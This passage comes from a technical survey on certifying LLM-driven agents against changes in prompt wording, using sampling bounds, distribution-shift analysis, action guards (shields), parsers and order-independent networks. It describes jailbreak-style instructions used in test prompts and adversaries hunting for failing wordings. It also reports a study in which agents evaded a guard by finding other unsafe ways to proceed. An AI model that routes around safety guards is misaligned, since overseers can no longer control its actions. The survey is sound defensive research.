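| Is it necessary to stop? | Qwen2-VL-7B | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.79 to 0.90 |

The correct answer to the first question is always yes, because the road is clear. Qwen2-VL gave this answer for 83% of the images in clear weather but only 6% in heavy rain. Some of its mistakes may be reasonable caution. In one example, it advised against the turn because of poor visibility, and the judge function marked that answer wrong. A certificate therefore depends on the marking rule as well as the samples.

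### Random replies and varying prompts

So far, we have assumed that each prompt always leads to the same action. When the software samples the model's replies, a failure can come from the wording or from the particular reply sampled, and we can't tell which from one reply per prompt.

The difference matters for the agent that moves UP along the top row forever. If 1% of the replies in cell 1 are LEFT because every wording leads to LEFT 1% of the time, the agent eventually falls in, with a risk of 1 under every encoder. If instead 1% of the wordings always lead to LEFT and the others never do, the risk is 0 under 99% of the encoders. A test that draws a new wording and one reply each time gives the same 1% rate of LEFT replies in both cases.

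Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, keep the prompt fixed and study only the replies. They criticize earlier estimates of rare failures for focusing on the choice of prompt and neglecting the model's randomness. Their program searches the tree of possible replies and adds up the probabilities of the harmful ones it finds. It is more likely to follow words that move the network's internal state in a direction associated with harmful replies. Even if this guidance is poor, the sum can't exceed the true probability of harm, so it is a sound lower bound.

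In one experiment, Llama 3.2 was asked for the best ways to rob a bank, and ordinary sampling and the search each had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Sampling found no harmful reply, so at one temperature setting the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of a harmful reply ran from 0 to 0.1. The search proved that this probability was at least 1.3 in a million. A probability this small makes no difference for many purposes, but for the agent in the top row, a one-in-a-million chance of LEFT in cell 1 already brings the risk to 1. The method can prove that a bad reply is possible under one prompt, but it can't prove that a prompt is safe, and its result doesn't extend to other prompts.

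In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) bound the probability from above and below, and then also sample prompts. For each prompt, their program keeps a tree of partial replies and always extends the most probable unfinished one. Suppose that, for a prompt about cell 1, the finished replies the parser reads as UP have a total probability of 0.90, the other finished replies 0.04, and the unfinished ones 0.06. The probability of UP then lies between 0.90 and 0.96. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of extending replies reaches a given precision with fewer passes through the network.

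In one study, a prompt is "safe" if the lower bound on the probability of an acceptable reply is at least 0.9, "risky" if the upper bound is below 0.9, and "open" otherwise. The researchers built a distribution of prompts by combining basic requests with randomly selected instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. They drew 300 prompts for each of three tasks and tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

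| Unacceptable reply | Prompts in the distribution | Certified risky, out of 300 (lowest and highest model) | Lower limit on the risky share, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains a leaked email address | 10,000 | 145 and 162 | 43% and 48% |
| continues a program insecurely | 4,096 | 97 and 155 | 27% and 46% |
| toxic text | 5,000 | 54 and 281 | 14% and 90% |

These figures can guarantee that a model is risky, but not that it is safe, because they count open prompts as not risky. The true share of risky prompts may therefore be higher than the upper end of the interval. A safety guarantee has to count open prompts as failures. On toxicity, the best model, Qwen3-4B, had 142 safe prompts, 54 risky ones and 104 open ones. Counting the risky and open prompts as failures gives 158 out of 300. The resulting guarantee is weak, with an upper limit of about 58% on the share of prompts that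 aren't safe.

Sampling also seems unnecessary here because the distributions Wadhwa and colleagues use have at most 10,000 prompts, although they write that such distributions are typically too large to enumerate. At their reported average speeds, checking every prompt would take about an hour for email addresses and less than six hours for each of the other tasks. This would replace the confidence interval with sound bounds on the exact share. Sampling becomes worthwhile for larger sets, such as the 1,875,000 renderings per state in Stock Market.

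The deployment determines whether an engineer should examine all possible replies or only typical ones. Chaudhary and colleagues tried both approaches on prompts that try to extract an email address. Using one reply per prompt under the default settings, they certified that Llama 3.2 and Qwen3-4B withhold the address with a probability between 0.94 and 0.99. When they used BEAVER to cover the whole distribution of replies, the average bounds over ten tests fell to between 0.39 and 0.90 for Llama and between 0.52 and 0.76 for Qwen. They attribute the gap to the default settings, which don't produce all possible replies. The higher figures therefore apply to a service that always uses these settings, while the lower ones matter more if users can download the model and change the settings.

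For an agent that replies with a single word, bounds like BEAVER's could supply the action probabilities that Gross and colleagues couldn't get from Ollama. But the method needs access to the model's token probabilities, and longer replies take more computation. BEAVER's experiments stopped at replies of 32 tokens, far fewer than a reasoning model usually writes before it names a move.

### Allowing a few bad encodings

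A certificate over encoders accepts that some of them may be unsafe. Wang and colleagues give a definition of robustness with the same allowance, although the changes they consider affect the network (noise, pruning or less precise arithmetic) and not the text. Let J(π^ξ) be the average return of a policy π after a change ξ. The size of ξ is at most δ, and a distribution ν says how likely each change is. Let J̄ be the average of J(π^ξ) over ν. The policy is (δ, ε, β)-probabilistically robust if

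Pr( J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε ) ≥ 1 − β, with ξ drawn from ν.

The probabilistic version allows the return to fall more than ε below the average for at most a share β of the changes. The uniform version requires J(π^ξ) ≥ J̄ − ε for every change of size up to δ. Wang and colleagues consider the uniform version too restrictive in practice and aim for the probabilistic one.

To apply the definition to wording, let ξ be an encoder, let J be the probability of staying out of the holes, and let the admitted set of encoders replace the limit δ. Suppose there are 100 equally likely templates, 99 with a risk of 0 and one with a risk of 1, so the average J is 0.99. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the policy is probabilistically robust but not uniformly robust, because one template always leads into a hole. A sample of 300 encoders would probably include that template, but if its share were one in a million, the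 sample would almost certainly miss it. In general, sampling can certify a β above zero, while uniform robustness requires a proof about every encoder.

The definition compares each return with the policy's own average, so a model that answers LEFT to every prompt counts as perfectly robust, even though its agent always falls into a hole. Replacing J̄ − ε with a fixed limit, such as a 0.8 probability of staying out of the holes, makes the definition useful for safety and gives the certificate over encoders from the table above, with β = 1%. Here β is the share of encoders that may be unsafe even if the sample is representative, and the 95% confidence accounts for the possibility that the sample is unrepresentative.

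### When the texts come from somewhere else

All these guarantees assume that the texts in deployment come from the certified distribution, and often they won't. A uniform distribution over a grammar gives an absurd format as much weight as the most common one, which could therefore be in the failing 1%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution of changes in deployment is generally unknown, and they train with a simple bell-shaped distribution instead.

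In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify models that classify other models' replies as safe or unsafe. They state that a certificate no longer applies if the generating model, its sampling settings, its system prompt or the distribution of prompts changes, and that a new one must then be computed.

The loss can be large. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tests a system that keeps a model's answer only if the model states enough confidence in it. When the confidence thresholds were chosen on one question set to keep the error rate below 20%, five models exceeded that limit on another set by 1 to 31 percentage points. This test changed the questions, which is a harsher shift than changing their wording. But the weather in the driving images also took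 Qwen2-VL from mostly right to almost always wrong.

If the distribution of texts shifts after certification, the failure rate rises by at most d, the total variation distance between the certified distribution and the one in deployment. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of texts. If q is at most 1% under the certified distribution and d is 5%, the failure rate in deployment is at most 6%. *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* includes a theorem about transfer to a nearby distribution of paraphrases. Showing that d is small is difficult, and d can be as high as 1 if users write texts that the certified distribution never produces.

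A single paraphrasing program can produce different distributions of paraphrases for different input texts. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that a program's paraphrases of a text may follow a different distribution from its paraphrases of one of those paraphrases, and measures the difference in total variation. A certificate for a program's paraphrases of "pos=6" may therefore not hold for its paraphrases of "row 1, column 2".

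A low average failure rate offers almost no protection against an adversary who controls the text. If 0.1% of the 1,875,000 renderings of a state are fatal, the adversary has 1,875 fatal renderings to choose from. An adversary who doesn't know which texts cause failures can try them at random, and with a failure rate of 1%, has an even chance of finding a failure within 69 attempts. BEAVER's test prompts include hostile instructions, but these are combined at random from a fixed list, while a real attacker can keep the combinations that work and improve them.

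One reply is to certify a broader distribution. If it contains ten kinds of text in equal shares, an overall failure rate below 0.1% guarantees a rate below 1% for each kind, even if all the failures occur in one of them. Certifying this takes 2,995 samples without a failure, compared with 300 to certify the 1% bound for a single kind. The model must also handle every kind of text in the mixture, including those that rarely occur in practice. The guarantee still doesn't cover kinds of text that nobody thought to include.

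The engineer can also certify again whenever the texts change. Each new certificate has its own chance of being wrong, so a long series needs stricter certificates to limit the total error. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) does something similar when it certifies several prompts on the same data, dividing the permitted error among them. For 20 successive certificates with a total error of 5%, each may be wrong with probability 0.25%, which takes about 600 clean samples instead of 300. The extra computing is modest on the frozen lake, but for Llama 3.2 in Stock Market each round would take more than four and a half days. Someone also has to notice the change in the texts, and the system runs without a valid certificate until the new one is ready.

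If an adversary chooses the wording, only a proof that covers every text in a set is enough. Such a proof needs no probability distribution, but it is either very slow or limited to a small set, and it applies only if the adversary cannot use texts outside that set.

Sampling and exhaustive checking can be combined if an adversary controls only some of the choices. Suppose the format of the Stock Market prompt is chosen at random, but an adversary picks the order of the five fields. The engineer can draw 300 formats, check all 120 orders of each, and count a format as a failure if any order breaks the limit. On one machine this takes about nine months instead of 40 years. If no format fails, the engineer can state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the formats are safe in every order.

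## Ways to make the guarantee independent of wording

An engineer can also change the system so that a guarantee no longer depends on wording, rather than only asking which texts the existing system handles safely. Training on several formats only makes a model less sensitive to wording, but four other designs can give exact guarantees, each of which needs a new assumption.

### One template for every text

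The program D from earlier reads a text and returns the state it describes. It can also run in the deployed system. When a text t arrives, D recovers the state, the encoder I writes that state into the verified template, and the model receives only the result. The system's action is then

O(f(I(D(t)))).

If D returns the true state s for every incoming text, the agent takes the action O(f(I(s))), so the induced chain is the one Storm has already checked. A user can write "pos=6" at one step and "row 1, column 2, counting from zero" at the next, and the certificate still holds. Hostile instructions in the text don't reach the model, because the template has no slot for them.

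A fixed format can also improve the model's accuracy. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026), in *Test-Time Symmetrization*, trained a small transformer to count the connections in graphs written in one standard format. It made no mistakes in that format but was 85% accurate on random rewritings of the graphs.

One misread value can defeat the guarantee. In Gross's version of Taxi, the tank holds 10 units of fuel, and every action outside the gas station uses one. Suppose Storm has proved that a taxi controlled by a certain model never runs out of fuel. The taxi is three moves from the station with 4 units left, and the user writes "fuel 40%". D ignores the percent sign, reads 40, and treats any number above 10 as a full tank. The model receives "fuel=10" and chooses a move away from the station, which would be sensible with a full tank. The taxi is now four moves away with 3 units left, so it will run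 out even if D reads every later text correctly.

A stricter D would reject a reading of 40, but it might still read "9 units used" as 9 units left. The system can catch this mistake by comparing each reading with the last one, because a taxi that had 2 units a moment ago and hasn't been to the station can't have 9 now.

A hand-written D rejects every text that its rules don't cover, and the system then has to ask the user to rephrase. A language model used as D would accept far more texts but would also make mistakes. When Tahmasebi and Weber had a language model reword descriptions of graphs, 88% of the new texts still described the same graph when it had 12 nodes, and 67% when it had 24. Reading a fuel level is much easier, but if D misreads each text with a probability of up to 1%, the earlier bound still allows the risk to rise by about 39 percentage points over 50 steps.

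The template also drops any information it has no slot for. If the user adds that the road to the station is closed, the model doesn't receive this warning.

### Checking the action instead of the text

A guard, or shield, is a program that checks each action before the system carries it out. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield that either gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, or checks the chosen action and replaces it if it isn't permitted. A language model may ignore a list in its prompt, so a guarantee requires either checking the action after the model chooses it or using software that blocks any reply not on the list.

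The program computes the permitted actions from the MDP. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, start from the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s, written v(s) here. The equation for v(s) is the same as the earlier one for the highest risk m(s), except that it takes a minimum over all available actions instead of a maximum over G(s).

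An action is permitted if the average of v over its next states equals v(s), so the action doesn't raise the lowest achievable risk.

If the system takes only permitted actions, the average of v over all possible runs stays at its starting value, v(s₀). Every run that has ended in a hole contributes a 1 to this average, so the probability of a fall can't exceed v(s₀). This argument doesn't depend on the model or its prompt, so it holds for paraphrases, false descriptions, random sampling, unreadable replies and hostile instructions. The guard keeps every executed action inside the permitted set, whatever G(s) contains, and the proof requires no queries to the model.

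On the frozen lake, v is 0 at the start because an agent that always moves UP never falls in. But a guard that allows no risk permits very few actions. It has to keep the agent out of cell 6, where every move risks a fall, and out of cell 10, where the only hole-free move can slip the agent into cell 6. The same reasoning excludes cell 9, then cells 8 and 13, and finally cells 4 and 14. Only the top row remains, with UP as the only permitted action in each cell. Any model behind this guard moves exactly like Mistral's agent, which never falls in but doesn't reach the frisbee either.

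A designer who wants the agent to reach the frisbee has to accept some risk. For example, a guard could enforce the best action in every cell except cell 6, where the model chooses freely. For any text, the risk is then at most 3/10, and the agent reaches the frisbee with probability at least 7/10. The drawback is that the model's choice matters in only one cell.

Guards that leave the model more freedom are harder to design. A common type blocks an action only if it would raise the lowest achievable risk by more than a set factor or amount. Heck and colleagues point out that such guards guarantee nothing about the total risk, because small risks add up.

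Heck and colleagues also prove that no guard can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave unchanged every policy that already meets it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action only in the left room meets the limit, as does one that takes it only in the right room. To leave both policies unchanged, the guard has to permit the fatal action in both rooms, and then a policy that takes it in both dies with probability 1. They therefore build guards that always enforce the limit and permit more as they process more recorded histories, although this can take many histories.

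Agents using software tools can also fail to finish their tasks under a guard. Dantas and colleagues review a study in which a guard stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but the agents found other unsafe ways to proceed. In most settings, fewer than one task in twenty ended with a correct result and no unsafe action. This is one study, and Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for most of their own main claims as very weak.

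The guard must get the true state from a source other than the text. For the taxi, it could permit an action only if the fuel left afterwards exceeds the number of moves to the station. A guard that reads the fuel gauge directly blocks the fatal move after the message "fuel 40%", while one that gets the fuel level from D calculates with 10 units and lets the taxi drive away.

In *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues (2026) propose a multi-agent design with this separation. The language model suggests an action in a fixed format, and the guard checks it against the system's own record of the state, not against a summary the model wrote. The state also must not change between the check and the action. They have not yet implemented the design.

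The MDP must also be correct. Alshiekh and colleagues allow a simplified model, provided that it covers everything the real environment can do. If the real ice sometimes carried the agent backwards and the MDP left this out, the guard would still permit UP in cell 1, even though that move could end in hole 5.

### A policy that reads no text

A deployer can also limit the language model to building the controller. In Gross's work on weight-space programming, the model receives the PRISM file, the PCTL formula, a short description of the task and the shape of a small neural network, and writes all the network's weights as numbers. The finished network takes the state variables as integers, so the wording of states cannot affect the running system.

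Simple rules translate directly into weights. Write relu(z) for the larger of z and 0, which is what each neuron in the network computes. Two neurons can then test whether the taxi has at least 4 units of fuel:

relu(fuel − 3) − relu(fuel − 4).

The result is 0 for up to 3 units and 1 for 4 or more. If g₁ and g₂ are the results of two such tests, a neuron in the next layer computes relu(g₁ + g₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both are 1.

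The language model also lists 5 to 20 states with the action the network should take in each, and a program runs the network on them to catch errors in the weights. In an optional repair step, the language model receives the states where the network's action isn't optimal and edits the weights. Storm then checks whether the network satisfies the formula. If it doesn't, the language model receives the computed probability, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and tries again.

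Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro three times each on Frozen Lake, Taxi and Stock Market. All 18 runs reached the optimal probability with the first network, before any repair. Gross then set a harder requirement for the taxi:

P≥1(¬(passenger ∧ fuel < 4) U jobs_done = 2).

The taxi must complete two jobs and, until then, never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. All six runs ended with a network that satisfied this formula. In one of them, DeepSeek's first network satisfied it with probability 1, although it chose the optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The repair step raised this accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability fell to 0. After one round of feedback from Storm, the probability returned to 1.

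Accuracy also includes states that the taxi never reaches, and it can be high even when a single action is fatal. Without the final check, the repaired network would have looked like a great improvement.

A different wording of the task might lead the language model to write a different network. This doesn't weaken the certificate, because Storm checks whichever network results, and that network's weights no longer change. The certificate does assume that sensors report the variables correctly and that the MDP matches the environment.

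The guarantee also covers only the task that Storm checked. Gross took the six networks written for two taxi jobs and tested them on three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The failures occurred in states that the two-job check never examined, because the episode had already ended.

The method is limited to small networks so far. The largest had two hidden layers of 32 neurons, and 40 of the 95 answers had the wrong shape, usually because a matrix had a few rows too many or too few. For tasks of this size, Storm can compute the optimal actions itself, as it did for the repair step, so a table of those actions could replace the network. A network is more useful where a table would be too large, or where the network generalizes, as four of the six did.

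### Networks that ignore order

A designer can also make some changes in the text harmless inside the language model. A transformer gets information about order in two ways. Each token has a position number, and a mask determines which other tokens it can draw information from, usually only the earlier ones. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, change both for marked parts of a prompt. Applied to the five fields of the Stock Market prompt, their method works like this:

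1. All five fields start at the same position number, and the text after them continues from the end of the longest field.
2. Tokens in one field receive no information from the other fields. The text after the fields receives information from all of them.

Attention computes a weighted sum over tokens, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Since the position numbers and the mask are now the same for every order of the fields, so is the output. One query therefore covers all 120 orders of the state line, and a chain of 691 states needs 691 queries instead of 82,920. However, the modified network is a new f, so a certificate for the original model doesn't apply to it.

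The proof assumes exact arithmetic. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, applied the same idea to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They tested 75 questions, each with four possible answers, in all 24 orders of the answers. The ordinary model gave the same answer in every order for 49% of the questions, and the modified model did so for 93%. The remaining changes came from rounding in 16-bit arithmetic. With 32-bit numbers, or with 16-bit numbers and a fixed order of computation, the modified model gave the same answer in every order for all the questions.

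The guarantee covers only changes in the order of the marked parts. It doesn't cover changes to word order within a part, the use of synonyms, different separators, or a switch from "pos=6" to coordinates. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that numbering the parts removes the guarantee, because the numbers change when the parts move. Someone also has to mark the parts correctly. *RoToR* (2025) points out that real inputs often mix parts whose order is irrelevant with parts whose order matters. A list of the taxi's past moves, for example, loses its meaning if the model ignores the order.

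Blocking information between parts has a drawback. In *One Pass, Any Order* (2026), which uses this approach to rank recommendations, the model scores each candidate without any information about the others. But some separation is necessary. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) shows that a network can confuse different prompts if every token can draw on every other and the parts share position numbers. For example, swapping the 3 and the 5 in "buying price 3" and "selling price 5" wouldn't change the output, so the model couldn't distinguish two different states of the market.

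These changes can also lower accuracy, because the model didn't encounter such inputs in training. Average accuracy fell in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and test that Cheng and colleagues tried. Further training can make up for the loss. Egressy and Stühmer trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on school science questions with and without the changes. The ordinary version averaged 55.2% over all orders of the answers, but it answered only 23.7% of the questions correctly in every order. The order-independent version scored 57.8% on both measures.

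For named fields, a simpler solution is to have a program sort them alphabetically before the model receives them, which gives the same guarantee without changing the network. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) notes that restoring a standard order is enough for order invariance. But it also proves that a simplified transformer with only attention layers can't learn to do this itself, which is a good reason to leave the sorting to a program.

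Tahmasebi and Weber also leave the network unchanged. They send the model several rewritings of a prompt and combine the answers. Using all 120 orders of the Stock Market fields makes the result independent of the order in which the fields arrive, but every decision takes 120 queries. A random sample of rewritings comes close to the full average, and the sample size has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of rewritings. However, this guarantee limits the average error over all starting orders, so the error can still be large for a particular order.

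### Trust, flexibility and open-ended tasks

The designs differ in what they assume and in what the engineer has to do when the language model changes.

| Design | Assumptions besides a correct MDP | Flexibility lost | If the language model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template | D reads every text correctly | information without a slot in the template | verify again |
| Action guard | the guard receives the true state | blocked actions, sometimes the goal itself | no new proof for safety |
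| Numeric network | sensors report every variable correctly | all use of text in operation | no effect on the finished network |
| Order-independent network | correctly marked parts, precise or fixed-order arithmetic | direct exchange between parts | modify and verify again |

An engineer can combine a template with a guard that reads the fuel gauge. If Storm has verified the combined system, the taxi is guaranteed to complete its jobs as long as D reads correctly. If D makes a mistake, the taxi may fail to deliver a passenger, but it doesn't run out of fuel.

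Many tasks have no complete list of state variables. An assistant that answers email acts on whatever people write, so a template or a numeric network has no fixed set of values to work with. An order-independent network can still process a set of messages, but without an MDP the proof shows only that their order doesn't affect the model's choice. The model may choose the same harmful action in every order.

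A guard is the best way to make the guarantee independent of wording, because it needs only the variables that matter for safety. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields from only the safety-relevant part of an MDP. A guard for the email assistant could compare each recipient with an approved list and ignore the rest of the message. This check is exact because the mail program stores the address as data.

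Other rules, such as a ban on sending confidential plans, depend on what a text means. For these rules, *MENTOR* (2026), a guard for agents that use tools, uses a second language model to read the task and the tools' outputs and assign labels from a fixed vocabulary. An exact program then applies the rules to these labels. The check is therefore only as reliable as the labels, and a new wording can lead to a wrong label, just as "fuel 40%" led to a wrong fuel level.

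Nasiri and colleagues are more cautious. They define the exact effect of only one type of action, a call in which two agents exchange what they know, and don't define the effects of free-form messages. If an action could have serious consequences and has no formal definition, their design sends it to a human reviewer. An approved action must still pass the guard.
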